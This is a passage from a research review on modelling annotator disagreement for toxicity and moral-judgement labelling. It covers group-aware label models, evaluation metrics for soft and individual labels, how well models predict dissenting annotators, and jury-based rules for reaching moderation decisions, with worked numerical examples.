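*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) also builds groups into the model from the start, replacing Dawid and Skene's single true label for each item with one true label per group. Annotator j reports their group's true label with probability θⱼ and otherwise "spams", which covers any answer produced in another way, whether careless or sincere. A spam answer follows the annotator's own habits and matches the group's label only by chance.

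Suppose that A, B and C, who called the tweet about Democrats offensive, belong to one political group, and that D and E belong to another. Let θ be 0.8 for everyone and spam answers be coin tosses, so each person gives the true label 90% of the time. Suppose also that both labels are equally likely beforehand. If the tweet has a single true label, the three-to-two vote makes "offensive" 90% probable. If each group has its own true label, "offensive" is 99.9% probable for the first group and "not offensive" is 98.8% probable for the second.

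Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, about a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, conventional methods recovered the minority's labels less accurately, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has one correct label. If annotators were assigned at random, a third of items would have no minority annotator and another 41% would have only one. When a group hasn't labelled an item, NUTMEG estimates the group's label from other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers.

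The artificial annotators fit NUTMEG's central assumption that everyone in a group holds the same view of an item, but members of real groups disagree. If D belonged to the same group as A, B and C, the model would treat D's dissent as spam. In D3CODE, where no group's internal agreement exceeded 0.18, NUTMEG would probably remove much sincere disagreement this way. Ivey and colleagues also report that models trained on NUTMEG's labels made significantly better predictions on real data than models trained on conventionally aggregated labels. The method doesn't require demographic groups, so researchers could instead group annotators by how they label.

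### A mixture of demographic experts

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes DEM-MoE, a model that uses group patterns to predict ratings but can predict different ratings for members of the same group. The model combines vectors for the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. A small network uses the combined vector to choose two or three "experts", subnetworks with their own parameters, and the model combines their outputs to predict a rating. Extra terms in the loss encourage the experts to specialise in different groups.

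They compared DEM-MoE with five other models on five datasets, none of which contains moral verdicts on acts. It had the lowest error for every demographic group on toxicity, and did best for most groups on offensiveness and on ratings of how doctors talk to patients. On politeness, it only tied with the best models for some groups. A fine-tuned Llama did better on the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographics had the weakest relation to ratings.

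Xu and colleagues took their toxicity labels from the same dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023. Their results may have differed because they drew on about 17,000 annotators instead of 5,000 and let attributes combine. In addition, only 40% of the annotators appeared in both training and test data, which gives demographics more opportunity to improve predictions. But DEM-MoE also learns a vector for each annotator, and the models it outperformed differ from it in architecture as well as in the information they receive, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the demographics contributed. Shuffling people between groups, as in the 2023 experiment, would test this more directly.

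Xu and colleagues also asked language models to play annotators with given demographics. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, predicted toxicity and safety ratings better than a program that guessed the dataset's average for every annotator. But it did worse than that program on politeness and doctors' communication, with average errors of 0.93 and 1.02 on a five-point scale, compared with the program's 0.85 and 0.87.

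### Stereotypes and visible differences

If 55% of women and 45% of men find a post offensive, a model that outputs 0.55 for women and 0.45 for men describes the groups accurately. A filter that hides posts when the probability is above 0.5 would then hide this one from all women and show it to all men, although the groups differ by only ten points. Because of their gender, 45% of the people in each group would get the opposite of what they wanted. Xu and colleagues warn that their own method could "essentialize" identity, meaning that it could treat a group's tendency as an inherent trait of its members.

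Ignoring group membership can also hide a filter's errors. A filter can work well on average while repeatedly contradicting one community's judgements, and nobody can detect this without knowing which labels came from that community's members. Demographic data let researchers measure errors for each group without assuming that its members think alike. This is the strongest reason to collect the data, even if they don't improve the filter's predictions.

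Davani and colleagues say that a group's tendency to find more content offensive doesn't mean moderation policy should differ for that group, and that no culture's labels are more correct than another's. The results on racist beliefs show why developers can't simply give every group its own standard. Annotators with such beliefs label content systematically differently from the rest, but few people would conclude that a filter should tolerate more anti-Black abuse on their behalf.

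### What measured moral values offer

A moral questionnaire measures an individual's values, so two women of the same age and country can get different scores. The scores can also help to explain a judgement. If someone objects to a sexual joke, knowing that they care strongly about purity helps to explain the objection in a way that knowing their age doesn't. A new annotator can also complete the questionnaire before labelling anything.

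Some evidence suggests that such measures predict judgements better than demographics do. Orlikowski and colleagues mention work on sexism by Jiang and colleagues (2024), in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than annotators' demographics. But a question explains less the closer it is to the labelling task. A scale of racist beliefs may predict who will tolerate a racist post largely because the scale and the label measure the same opinion. Broad values such as care or loyalty explain more and apply to more tasks, but the mixed results for D3CODE's moral clusters suggest that people who share these values can still judge the same comment differently.

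People could also spend the time a questionnaire takes on labelling. Responding to D3CODE's 36 statements takes about as many answers as labelling 36 posts, and the experiments on known annotators suggest that a person's own labels predict their later ones better than a questionnaire does. A fair test would give new users either the questionnaire or the same number of posts to label, then compare how well a model predicts their answers to new material. The questionnaire might do better when that material is unlike anything they have labelled, for instance if a model is given someone's verdicts on insults and must predict what they think of a broken promise.

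## Testing a model when there is no single right label

A model that always gives the majority label is 100% accurate against majority labels, but on an item that split three to two, it agrees with only 60% of the annotators. In the dataset that contains the tweet about Democrats, a model that always matched the majority would agree with 77% of the individual labels on the tweets that most annotators called offensive. Better training can't raise these agreement rates as long as the model gives everyone the same answer.

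Testing models against a single label can rank them differently from testing how well they predict individual annotators' labels. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the model version that best predicted individual annotators did worst against aggregated labels.

### Scoring a classifier against individuals

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured the gap on real data. Its largest dataset had 1.8 million online comments, each judged as toxic or not by four to ten annotators.

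They didn't simply compare the classifier with every label, because annotators sometimes contradict themselves. They scored it against each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. Someone who departs from their primary label with probability f gives two different answers to a repeated question with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

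f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

People changed their answer 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, so f is 0.176. For a yes-or-no question, if a share p of the labels are "toxic", the estimated share of primary labels that are "toxic" is (p − f) / (1 − 2f), or zero if that is negative. For a comment that 60% of annotators called toxic, the estimate is 65%.

The table compares a popular classifier with a hypothetical one that always matches the majority's judgement. ROC AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags. In the rows for individuals, each person's judgement of a comment counts as a separate case.

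| Classifier | Scored against | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real | Individuals' primary labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Always matches the majority | Majority labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always matches the majority | Individuals' primary labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

A recall of 0.494 means that just over half of all "toxic" judgements were on comments that the majority judged non-toxic. A filter that always followed the majority would leave those comments up.

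The gap was much smaller for questions with clearer answers. A classifier that always gave the majority label would match 99.7% of individual judgements about which sense a word has and 91.1% about what a photograph shows, but only 62.6% about whether an article is credible.

The majority-matching classifier has the highest possible accuracy but not the highest possible recall, although Gordon and colleagues describe its scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. A classifier that flagged every comment would have a recall of 1, and the real classifier's recall is already slightly above the majority-matching classifier's 0.494. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who found them toxic could also have a higher ROC AUC than one that only outputs yes or no.

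The adjustment for inconsistent answers removes only some of the noise. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, using that person's most common answer as the primary label. The adjustment closed 27% of the gap in accuracy between scoring on single labels and scoring on these more reliable ones. It can also erase rare views. If 10% of annotators consistently object to a comment and f is 0.12, the formula returns zero, which means all their objections are counted as slips. It is safer to report the unadjusted score as well, even though it counts every slip as a view.

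### Predicting the distribution and predicting each person

Gordon and colleagues' method measures how many people would accept a single decision, which suits a filter that must either remove a comment or leave it up. It can't show whether a model has learned how opinions are split, or who would object. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued more generally that tests should account for disagreement, as datasets and training methods had begun to do.

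In the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, Leonardelli and colleagues used soft-label evaluation for predictions of the annotators' shares and perspectivist evaluation for predictions of each annotator's label. For labels with no natural order, they scored the predicted shares by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the annotators' share p꜀ and the model's probability q꜀ for each label c:

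Σ |p꜀ − q꜀|

The tweet about Democrats has shares of 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive". If a model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The distance can range from 0 to 2.

Manhattan distance doesn't account for how far apart the labels are, which matters when annotators use a scale. In one item from the competition, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose two models give the correct probabilities to ratings 1 and 2, but one puts the remaining 0.25 on rating 4 and the other puts it on rating 6. Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.5, although the first model's prediction is much closer to the ratings people gave.

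Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. For the first model, 0.25 of the probability has to move one step, from 4 to 3, so the distance is 0.25. For the second, the same amount has to move three steps, so the distance is 0.75. A scale from "fine" to "very wrong" also needs a measure that accounts for how far apart the labels are.

For individual predictions, the simplest measure is the error rate, the share of annotators whose label the model gets wrong. If a model predicts that A, B, C and D will call the tweet offensive and that E won't, it is wrong only about D, so its error rate is 0.2. A model that predicts "offensive" for everyone has an error rate of 0.4. For ratings on a scale, the competition used the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the scale's range. If a model predicts 1, 1, 2 and 5 for the four people who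 rated Steve's exchange, it is two points off for one of them and right for the other three. The average error is 0.5 points, which is 0.1 when divided by the range of 5.

### Why the competition dropped cross-entropy

Earlier editions scored predicted shares by cross-entropy, a common training loss. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it because Rizzi and others had shown in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively. Xu and Jurgens summarise the complaint as a lack of symmetry and fair penalties.

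The tweet about Democrats illustrates both problems. The annotators' share for "offensive" is 0.6, so predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 are both off by 0.3 and have a Manhattan distance of 0.6. Their cross-entropies are 0.98 and 0.87, so cross-entropy penalises the overestimate more than the equally large underestimate. If the annotators' share were 0.9 and the model predicted 0.6, the error would still be 0.3, but the cross-entropy would be only 0.55.

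Cross-entropy includes the annotators' disagreement, so its average over a test set depends on how divided they are as well as on the model's predictions. A single item can also dominate that average, because the penalty for overconfidence has no upper limit.

Manhattan distance is also flawed, because it can give a better score to a model that ignores a minority view. Suppose that 10% of the public objects to a certain kind of joke and that five randomly chosen people label each joke in the test set. On 59% of the jokes, none of the five people will object. A model that correctly predicts 0.1 every time has an average distance of 0.24 from the soft labels, while a model that always predicts zero has an average distance of 0.20.

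Wasserstein distance has the same flaw. Cross-entropy and the squared difference between the shares don't, and the squared difference also avoids cross-entropy's unlimited penalties. Researchers could therefore report squared differences as well, or collect more labels for the test items, since with 50 people per joke, predicting 0.1 also gives the lowest Manhattan distance.

### Results of the 2025 competition

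Fifteen teams submitted predictions for at least one of the four datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues ranked the teams on each dataset, treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties, and averaged the ranks. Opt-ICL, Sorensen and Choi's system for predicting annotators' labels from their past labels, came first in both kinds of test. The three leading systems all predicted individual annotators' labels and calculated the shares from them.

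The irony results show why the two tests are worth running separately.

| System | Manhattan distance from soft labels | Error rate on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.289 |
| PromotionGo | 0.428 | did not enter |
| BoN Appetit | 0.466 | 0.414 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.518 | 0.316 |
| Random answers | 0.687 | 0.499 |

PromotionGo tied for first place on soft labels without using any information about annotators. BoN Appetit and DeMeVa, the system built by Ignatev and colleagues, predicted the shares about equally well, so a developer who saw only the distances would have no reason to prefer either system. But BoN Appetit got 41% of individual labels wrong, much worse than always guessing the most frequent label, while DeMeVa got 30% wrong.

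Opt-ICL was the only system that predicted individual annotators' irony labels significantly better than always giving the most frequent label, and its advantage was small. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators (506) made their individual labels hard to predict.

Systems did much better on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people had labelled every item. A BERT-based system called twinhter had an error rate of 0.124 on inference, compared with 0.345 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent label. The annotators had also written explanations for their labels on these two datasets, and the leading systems used those explanations. A content filter would rarely have them, so the results probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

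None of the four 2025 datasets contains moral judgements. The 2023 edition included hate speech, misogyny and offensive language, but its organisers scored only majority labels and soft labels. Neither edition therefore tested how well systems predict an individual's moral judgements. Every annotator in the 2025 test sets also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new annotator.

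### Annotators who disagree with others are harder to predict

An average error rate can also hide which annotators a model predicts poorly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested 15 methods of predicting annotators on 46 English datasets. The methods ranged from simple averages to language models with a separate output head for each annotator. The datasets included judgements from Social Chemistry 101, several collections of hate speech and the dataset with the tweet about Democrats.

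Each annotator received a disagreement score, which is the share of the other annotators who gave a text a different label, averaged over all the texts that person labelled. On the tweet about Democrats, annotator A disagreed with two of the other four people, so A's score for that tweet is 0.5. D disagreed with three, so D's score is 0.75.

They then estimated how error changes with disagreement when the same method predicts different people's labels in the same dataset. Error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual labels, after dividing by the range of the scale. The analysis also accounted for the share of texts each person had labelled and the number of their labels in the test set.

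| Annotator is one standard deviation higher in | Change in normalised squared error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Share of texts left unlabelled | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

For yes-or-no answers, an increase of 0.025 means two or three more mistakes per hundred labels. The gap between someone who disagrees unusually often and someone who does so unusually rarely would be several times larger. The conclusion held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out each family of methods in turn and when they changed the mix of datasets.

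Annotator models are supposed to help the people whom a majority label ignores. If the models work worst for those people, developers could keep every label and still serve the majority best. An average score would hide this, because there are fewer dissenters, so the models' errors on them affect it less.

The finding doesn't show why dissenters are harder to predict. A model may have too few like-minded people to learn from, so it pulls a dissenter's predicted labels towards the majority's. Careless annotators would produce the same correlation, because random answers differ from other people's and can't be predicted. The test design probably contributes too. Lowmanstone and colleagues held out individual labels instead of whole texts, so the methods usually had other people's labels for the same text. Those labels are much more useful for predicting the answers of someone who agrees with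 those people.

Asking annotators to label the same items more than once could help to separate these explanations. If an annotator departs from their usual answer with probability f, a model can predict at most 1 − f of their labels. The crowd workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment repeated 74% of their answers about offensive tweets. By Gordon and colleagues' formula, the limit for these workers is about 85%. A model that correctly predicts 65% of a dissenter's labels is failing that person if the limit is 90%, but has little room to improve if the limit is 67%.

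Surprisingly, giving fewer labels had no clear effect. This doesn't show that a person's labels are of little use to a model, since people who label a lot may differ in other ways from those who label a little. When Sorensen and Choi directly reduced the number of past labels in the prompt, their system's predictions got worse.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want better predictions should focus on guidelines that increase agreement between annotators. For moral judgements, such guidelines could raise the model's score by removing from the data the views the model was supposed to learn.

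### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can predict someone's verdict correctly and still misrepresent their view. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to judge 500 short moral cases and give their reasons. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as two of the annotators matched each other.

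The people and the models differed more in their reasons. In one case, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the 100 cases about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, for 38% of their reasons. The three commercial models chose "morally wrong" for 57% of theirs.

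Suppose the case is changed so that the driver says, "No because I borrowed this car." Someone who rejected the original excuse as irrelevant should reject this one too, but a model that rejected the original because of the theft might accept it. Both reasons lead to the same verdict on the original case, so a test could include pairs of cases that differ only in the feature one of the reasons depends on.

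Annotators could select several principles as reasons for their judgements on cases of everyday wrongdoing, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of reasons by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. If one person selects harm and honesty and another selects harm and justice, the overlap is one third. The average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, but only 0.42 between people. Much of the difference in reasons therefore exists among people too, so the shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence of a systematic difference between people and models.

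The models may also have interpreted the categories differently, and the reason a model outputs may not be what produced its answer. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so other people might give different reasons. The study compared models with people in general, and one model can't be expected to match every annotator's reasons. The same check would be more demanding for an annotator model, because its reasons could be compared with those of the person it is meant to predict.

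### A test that reports dissenters separately

The following procedure would cover the main problems at moderate cost.

1. Hold out whole texts, so that the model never sees how anyone else labelled a test item. Hold out some annotators completely as well, and report results for them separately.
2. Ask the test annotators to label a sample of items again after at least two weeks, and use their answers to estimate the highest accuracy that a model could reach for each of them.
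3. If the model predicts how opinion divides, collect many labels for at least some test items. Report squared differences as well as Manhattan or Wasserstein distance.
4. If it predicts individuals, calculate an error rate for each person and then average over people, so that a few prolific annotators don't determine the result. Compare it with guessing each person's own most frequent label and with a model that has no information about annotators.
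5. For annotators in the training data, use their training labels to find the fifth who disagree most with others, and report the model's accuracy for them beside its accuracy for everyone else. Split the dissenters' results into items where they disagreed with the majority and items where they agreed.
6. Collect reasons for a sample of cases, and include altered versions that would change the verdict under one reason but not another.

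Choosing the dissenters from the training labels sets the group before any model is tested. Falk and Lapesa's score for the fifth of annotators for whom a model does worst is also useful, but that group can change between models, and some annotators may be in it by chance.

The two sets of items in step 5 detect opposite failures. A model that always predicts the majority label will be wrong on every yes-or-no item where a dissenter was outvoted. A model that assumes dissenters always oppose the majority will get all of those items right, but it will fail on the items where dissenters agreed with the majority.

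Developers also need to decide in advance how large a gap in accuracy between groups they would accept. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness tests in this field report differences between groups without saying what would count as fair. Equal accuracy is a poor target by itself, because a developer could achieve it by making predictions worse for the majority. It might be better to require the model to come equally close to the highest accuracy possible for each group. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of the majority's labels and 65% of the dissenters'. If both groups repeat their own answers 82% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is about 90% for each, so the model reaches it for the majority but falls 25 points short for the dissenters.

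## Reaching one decision from several moral views

A forum has to remove a post or leave it up, even if its filter accurately predicts each person's judgement of that post. Dataset makers who store only majority labels decide whose view counts before anyone trains the filter, but if they keep every label, somebody has to decide this when the filter is used. Fleisig and colleagues want that choice made openly, so that people can contest it. They describe a range of rules from "democratic", where everyone's judgement counts, to "expert-driven", where only some people's does. A medical question belongs near the expert end, and a question about a community's norms near the democratic end. A forum can adopt any of these rules without assuming that all the judgements are equally correct.

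### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing the people whose judgements a filter follows, roughly as a court seats a jury. Their method has four steps.

1. Train an annotator model. It combines vectors for the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups, using a design borrowed from systems that recommend films. It predicts how toxic each annotator would find a new comment, from 0 to 4.
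2. Specify the jury. A developer or moderator fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in each, such as a Black woman or a conservative.
3. Sample juries. The program randomly draws annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries.
4. Take the median of the 100 averages. If it is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the comment counts as toxic.

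The median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct errors that affect most of them. Annotator models also tend to be least accurate for people who often disagree with others, so votes from the seats meant for dissenters may be the least reliable. The jury's make-up can change with the topic. In one example, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women when a tweet mentions #MeToo.

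Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. When it predicted how these annotators would rate new comments, it was off by 0.61 points on average. A classifier that made one prediction per comment for all annotators was off by 0.90, and a version of the model given only annotators' demographic groups was off by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from modelling annotators as individuals.

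### The moderators' juries

Gordon and colleagues surveyed 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to find out what juries people would choose. The moderators read sample comments from an imaginary platform and filled 12 jury seats by race, gender and politics. The 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the original dataset's annotators, 74% of whom were white. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten said they prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

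On average, the juries reached a different decision from a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. These comments tended to be more divisive, with two annotators disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

Some of the 13.6% may be due to the change of model rather than the make-up of the juries, because the comparison changed both. Running a jury with the same make-up as the dataset through the annotator model would separate the two effects. The experiment also measured only how many decisions changed, not whether the new ones were better. Jurors had to come from the existing annotators, so a group with many seats but few annotators would be represented by the same people repeatedly. The researchers dropped about 4% of the seat descriptions because too few annotators matched them.

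Later researchers took up parts of the design. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used a model instead of a person to work out whose judgement a post needs. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) predicted how individual moderators would vote and used the predictions to decide which posts need several human reviewers.

### One post under six rules

Suppose a woman who has left a strict church writes on her town's forum, "Anyone who still takes their daughters to that church is abusing them." An annotator model predicts how the forum's users would judge the post and how much harm they would see in each decision, on a scale from 0 to 10. All the numbers are invented.

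| Group | Share of users | Would remove the post | Average harm if it stays | Average harm if it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with no link to the church | 70% | 35% | 2 | 2 |
| Church members | 20% | 95% | 7 | 1 |
| Former members | 10% | 35% | 3 | 8 |

Six plausible rules lead to three different outcomes.

| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average harm | 3.1 if it stays, 2.4 if it goes | Remove |
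| Majority of users | 47% would remove it | Keep |
| Equal weight for each group | (35 + 95 + 35) / 3 = 55% would remove it | Remove |
| Protect the worst-off group | 7 if it stays (church members), 8 if it goes (former members) | Keep |
| Priority to the people the post targets | 95% of church members would remove it | Remove |
| Refer split cases | 47% against 53% | Moderators decide |

Many such rules are versions of one formula, a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, which is given in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025). The rule that minimizes average harm gives every user the same weight, so a group counts in proportion to its size. If the post stays, the average harm is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.1. The rule that protects the worst-off group puts all the weight on whichever group a decision would hurt most.

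Jury learning could apply the equal-weight rule by giving each group four of the 12 seats. If jurors vote independently, about 52% of such juries would have a majority for removing the post, 26% would tie and 22% would have a majority for keeping it. The median jury would vote seven to five for removal. A forum that published only the verdict would hide how easily another jury with the same make-up could have reached a different one.

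### Counting people, harms and groups

The majority rule needs only a yes or no from each person and is hard to manipulate by exaggerating. But it gives a user who would hardly care about the post as much say as a parent the post accuses of abuse. Average harm accounts for how strongly people feel, which is why it reverses the majority's decision here. But it requires one person's 7 to mean the same as another's, and people who expect their ratings to decide the case have a reason to inflate them.

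Most toxicity datasets lack the ratings needed to compare the harm of leaving a comment up with the harm of removing it. In jury learning, for example, the ratings measure only how bad a comment is. The cut-off of 1 is therefore the only allowance for the harm of removal, and it is the same for a pointless insult as for a former church member's warning to other parents.

Weighting each group equally stops the largest group from winning every time, but it gives a church member 3.5 times the influence of someone with no link to the church. The outcome also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer splits the unconnected users into religious and non-religious people, and 35% of each would remove the post, the average across the four groups falls to exactly 50% and the post stays up, although nobody has changed their mind.

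Protecting the worst-off group makes sense when one decision would badly hurt a few people and only inconvenience everyone else. In this example, though, both decisions hurt somebody badly, so the outcome depends on a one-point difference between two uncertain predictions. If church members' predicted harm were 9 instead of 7, the rule would remove the post. The rule also ignores how many people each decision hurts, and because it uses group averages, it can miss an individual who would suffer more than anyone in the group it protects.

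### Priority to the people a post targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue for listening to the group that a harmful post targets, because its members bear the consequences and probably know most about that kind of harm. The researchers' system predicts which groups a post targets and how annotators from those groups would rate it. It uses annotators' demographics and their answers to a short survey, including whether they think toxic posts are a problem. Its error in predicting the target group's average rating was 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about the annotators.

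Finding the target was harder. On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, the system's list of targeted groups was exactly right 58% of the time and at least partly right 81% of the time. When it missed a group, the post was most often about race. The rating error was also higher (0.80) on posts that the targeted group found at least slightly offensive, where mistakes matter most. These results may be good enough for finding posts for someone to recheck, one of the uses Fleisig, Abebe and Klein suggest, but not for removing posts automatically.

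Even with a perfect detector, a forum would face the harder problem of deciding which targets deserve priority. A post that criticises a government, a company or a powerful church also has a target, and always siding with the target would let powerful people veto criticism. The target groups in the study's results also include racist people. The forum could, for instance, give priority to people whom a post demeans for who they are over people it criticises for what they do. The church post falls between these two cases because it condemns a choice but applies that judgement to every parent in a religious community.

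Fleisig, Abebe and Klein acknowledge that their approach may struggle with posts that set groups against each other. Here, church members are the target, but the post's author complains that the church harms its own members' daughters. Prioritizing the people the post names would give no say to former members, who may know most about that harm.

### Referring split cases to moderators

Venire is an add-on for Reddit's moderation queue that uses predictions to bring in more human reviewers. It recommends a panel when it expects no side to win the support of at least 70% of the moderation team. It also prompts a moderator who is about to decide alone if it expects at least 80% of the team to disagree. Panel members can't see how others voted until they have voted themselves, and the majority decides. Hiding the votes matters because the effect of social pressure can't always be corrected afterwards.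 *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* proves that no rule can recover a group's true preference from votes under every pattern of influence, unless everyone wanted the same outcome to begin with.

Koshy and colleagues tested the idea by simulation. One randomly chosen rater decided each case, but selected cases went to a panel, which added a second rater and, if the two disagreed, a third. The researchers counted how often the decision matched the majority of all the raters. On the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, sending just over 30% of comments to panels worked nearly as well as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, crowd workers applied a Reddit forum's rule against rudeness, and about 60% of comments had to go to panels.

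Those results came from picking cases where the first rater's decision conflicted with the predicted majority. Picking the cases with the most evenly split predictions revealed more disagreement than choosing at random, but it didn't seem to make decisions more consistent. A panel adds little consistency when opinion is almost evenly split. If 80% of people would keep a post, one random reviewer keeps it 80% of the time and a panel of three keeps it 90% of the time. For the church post, which 53% would keep, a panel raises the figure only from 53% to 54%.

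A panel can still help with a split case, because its members can discuss their reasons and clarify the forum's rules. Koshy and colleagues interviewed moderators who expected this benefit but worried about extra work and delay. One said that if an answer takes three days, the post no longer matters. Another suggested using panels for appeals, so that the first decision takes effect at once. Six moderators later tried Venire on real reported comments in a test environment. Most found it helpful, and the predictions mainly influenced whether they asked for a panel. Because the trial took place outside a working forum, it can't show whether teams would keep up with the extra votes.

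If the forum refers the post to a panel, it also has to choose the panel's members and a rule for combining their votes. Three reviewers with no link to the church would keep the post 72% of the time, while three church members would keep it less than 1% of the time.

### Can a forum avoid the choice?

A platform could instead filter posts separately for each user. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) develops this kind of personalised moderation, using 100 profiles built from annotators who had each labelled between 10 and 25 items. Personal filters suit content that mainly bothers the person who reads it. But if the town forum hid the church post only from church members, their neighbours would still read the claim that church members abuse their daughters. Fleisig and colleagues point out that personalisation replaces the question of what to remove with that of when separate standards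 are acceptable.

They also suggest looking for outcomes that satisfy more than one preference. The forum could ask the author to describe what happened to her and drop the claim about every parent. Church members might accept that version, and former members would still have their warning. This works when people object to different features of a post, but not when one side wants the subject kept off the forum.

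### Who should set the weights?

In jury learning, whoever runs the software chooses the jury, whereas in an American court the two sides argue over the jurors. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish their juries' make-up, let anyone try alternatives, and give the people affected a way to object. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own policy. A company that chose the jury's make-up, the cut-off and the posts the jury sees is still responsible for the verdict.

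Whoever assigns the seats can change the verdict. With four seats for each group, the expected vote to remove the church post is 6.6 out of 12. Giving one church member's seat to someone with no link to the church lowers it to 6.0, which is no longer a majority. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. Critics could use this to show that a verdict is fragile, but a dishonest moderator could use it to get the verdict they want. It is safer to set the seats for each type of post before anyone sees what a jury would decide about a particular post.

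Even an honest person may pick a jury badly. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein note that the person may not recognise whom a post targets, or may favour jurors who share their own opinion. Detecting the target automatically removes that person's discretion at the moment of decision, but somebody still designed the detector and decided that targets should have priority. Users may find that choice harder to see than a list of 12 jury seats.

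If users voted on the weights, which seems fairer, the 70% of the forum with no link to the church could give themselves the most influence. This is less of a problem when users vote on general rules rather than on one post. Someone with no stake in this dispute may be the target in the next, so many users have a reason to support protections for targets. People who rarely expect to be targets have much less reason to, so a small community that constantly attracts abuse may need guaranteed seats or a right of appeal that a vote can't remove.

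### Views that deny other people's standing

Some people would vote to keep an abusive post because they think its targets don't belong on the forum. Counting their votes would let them use a shared decision to deny others a say in it. Gordon and colleagues say that in jury learning, a model built from racist jurors will be racist.

Excluding votes because of the reasons behind them is difficult. Suppose that a tenth of the users with no link to the church would keep the post because they want church members to leave the forum. Without those users, 50.5% of the remaining people would remove the post, which reverses the majority decision. Whoever chooses which votes to exclude can therefore determine the outcome. The reasons are also hard to identify, because an annotator model usually predicts only a label, and people who know that a reason disqualifies them can give a different one.

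A forum can avoid some of this by limiting what a vote may decide. It could rule in advance that nobody may call for excluding people because of their religion, and enforce that rule however many users object. Juries or panels would then decide only on posts the rule doesn't cover. The forum would still have to defend the rule as its own moral position, but it would apply one public standard to posts instead of judging privately which users hold acceptable opinions.

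### Simulated jurors and real participation

Jury learning uses a model to predict how annotators would judge posts they never saw, and most of the annotators rated only about 20 comments. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated jurors don't deliberate. The annotators also can't learn that the post's author grew up in the church, or change their minds after hearing from her. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier experiments which found that juries of real platform members can make decisions seem more legitimate. Those members took part themselves, so the experiments give little reason to expect the same from predicted judgements.

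Other simulations have even less connection to actual people. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) has 20 language models play jurors of 12 different ideologies in 500 criminal cases, which produced 432,000 decisions. Researchers can use such a test to study how the models behave, but a juror made from a description of an ideology doesn't carry anyone's vote. Xu and Jurgens warn that simulated annotators depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of model, and that describing a persona accounts for only a small part of the variation in people's answers. (In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), "jury" means something else again: a panel of language models chosen for their predicted reliability.)

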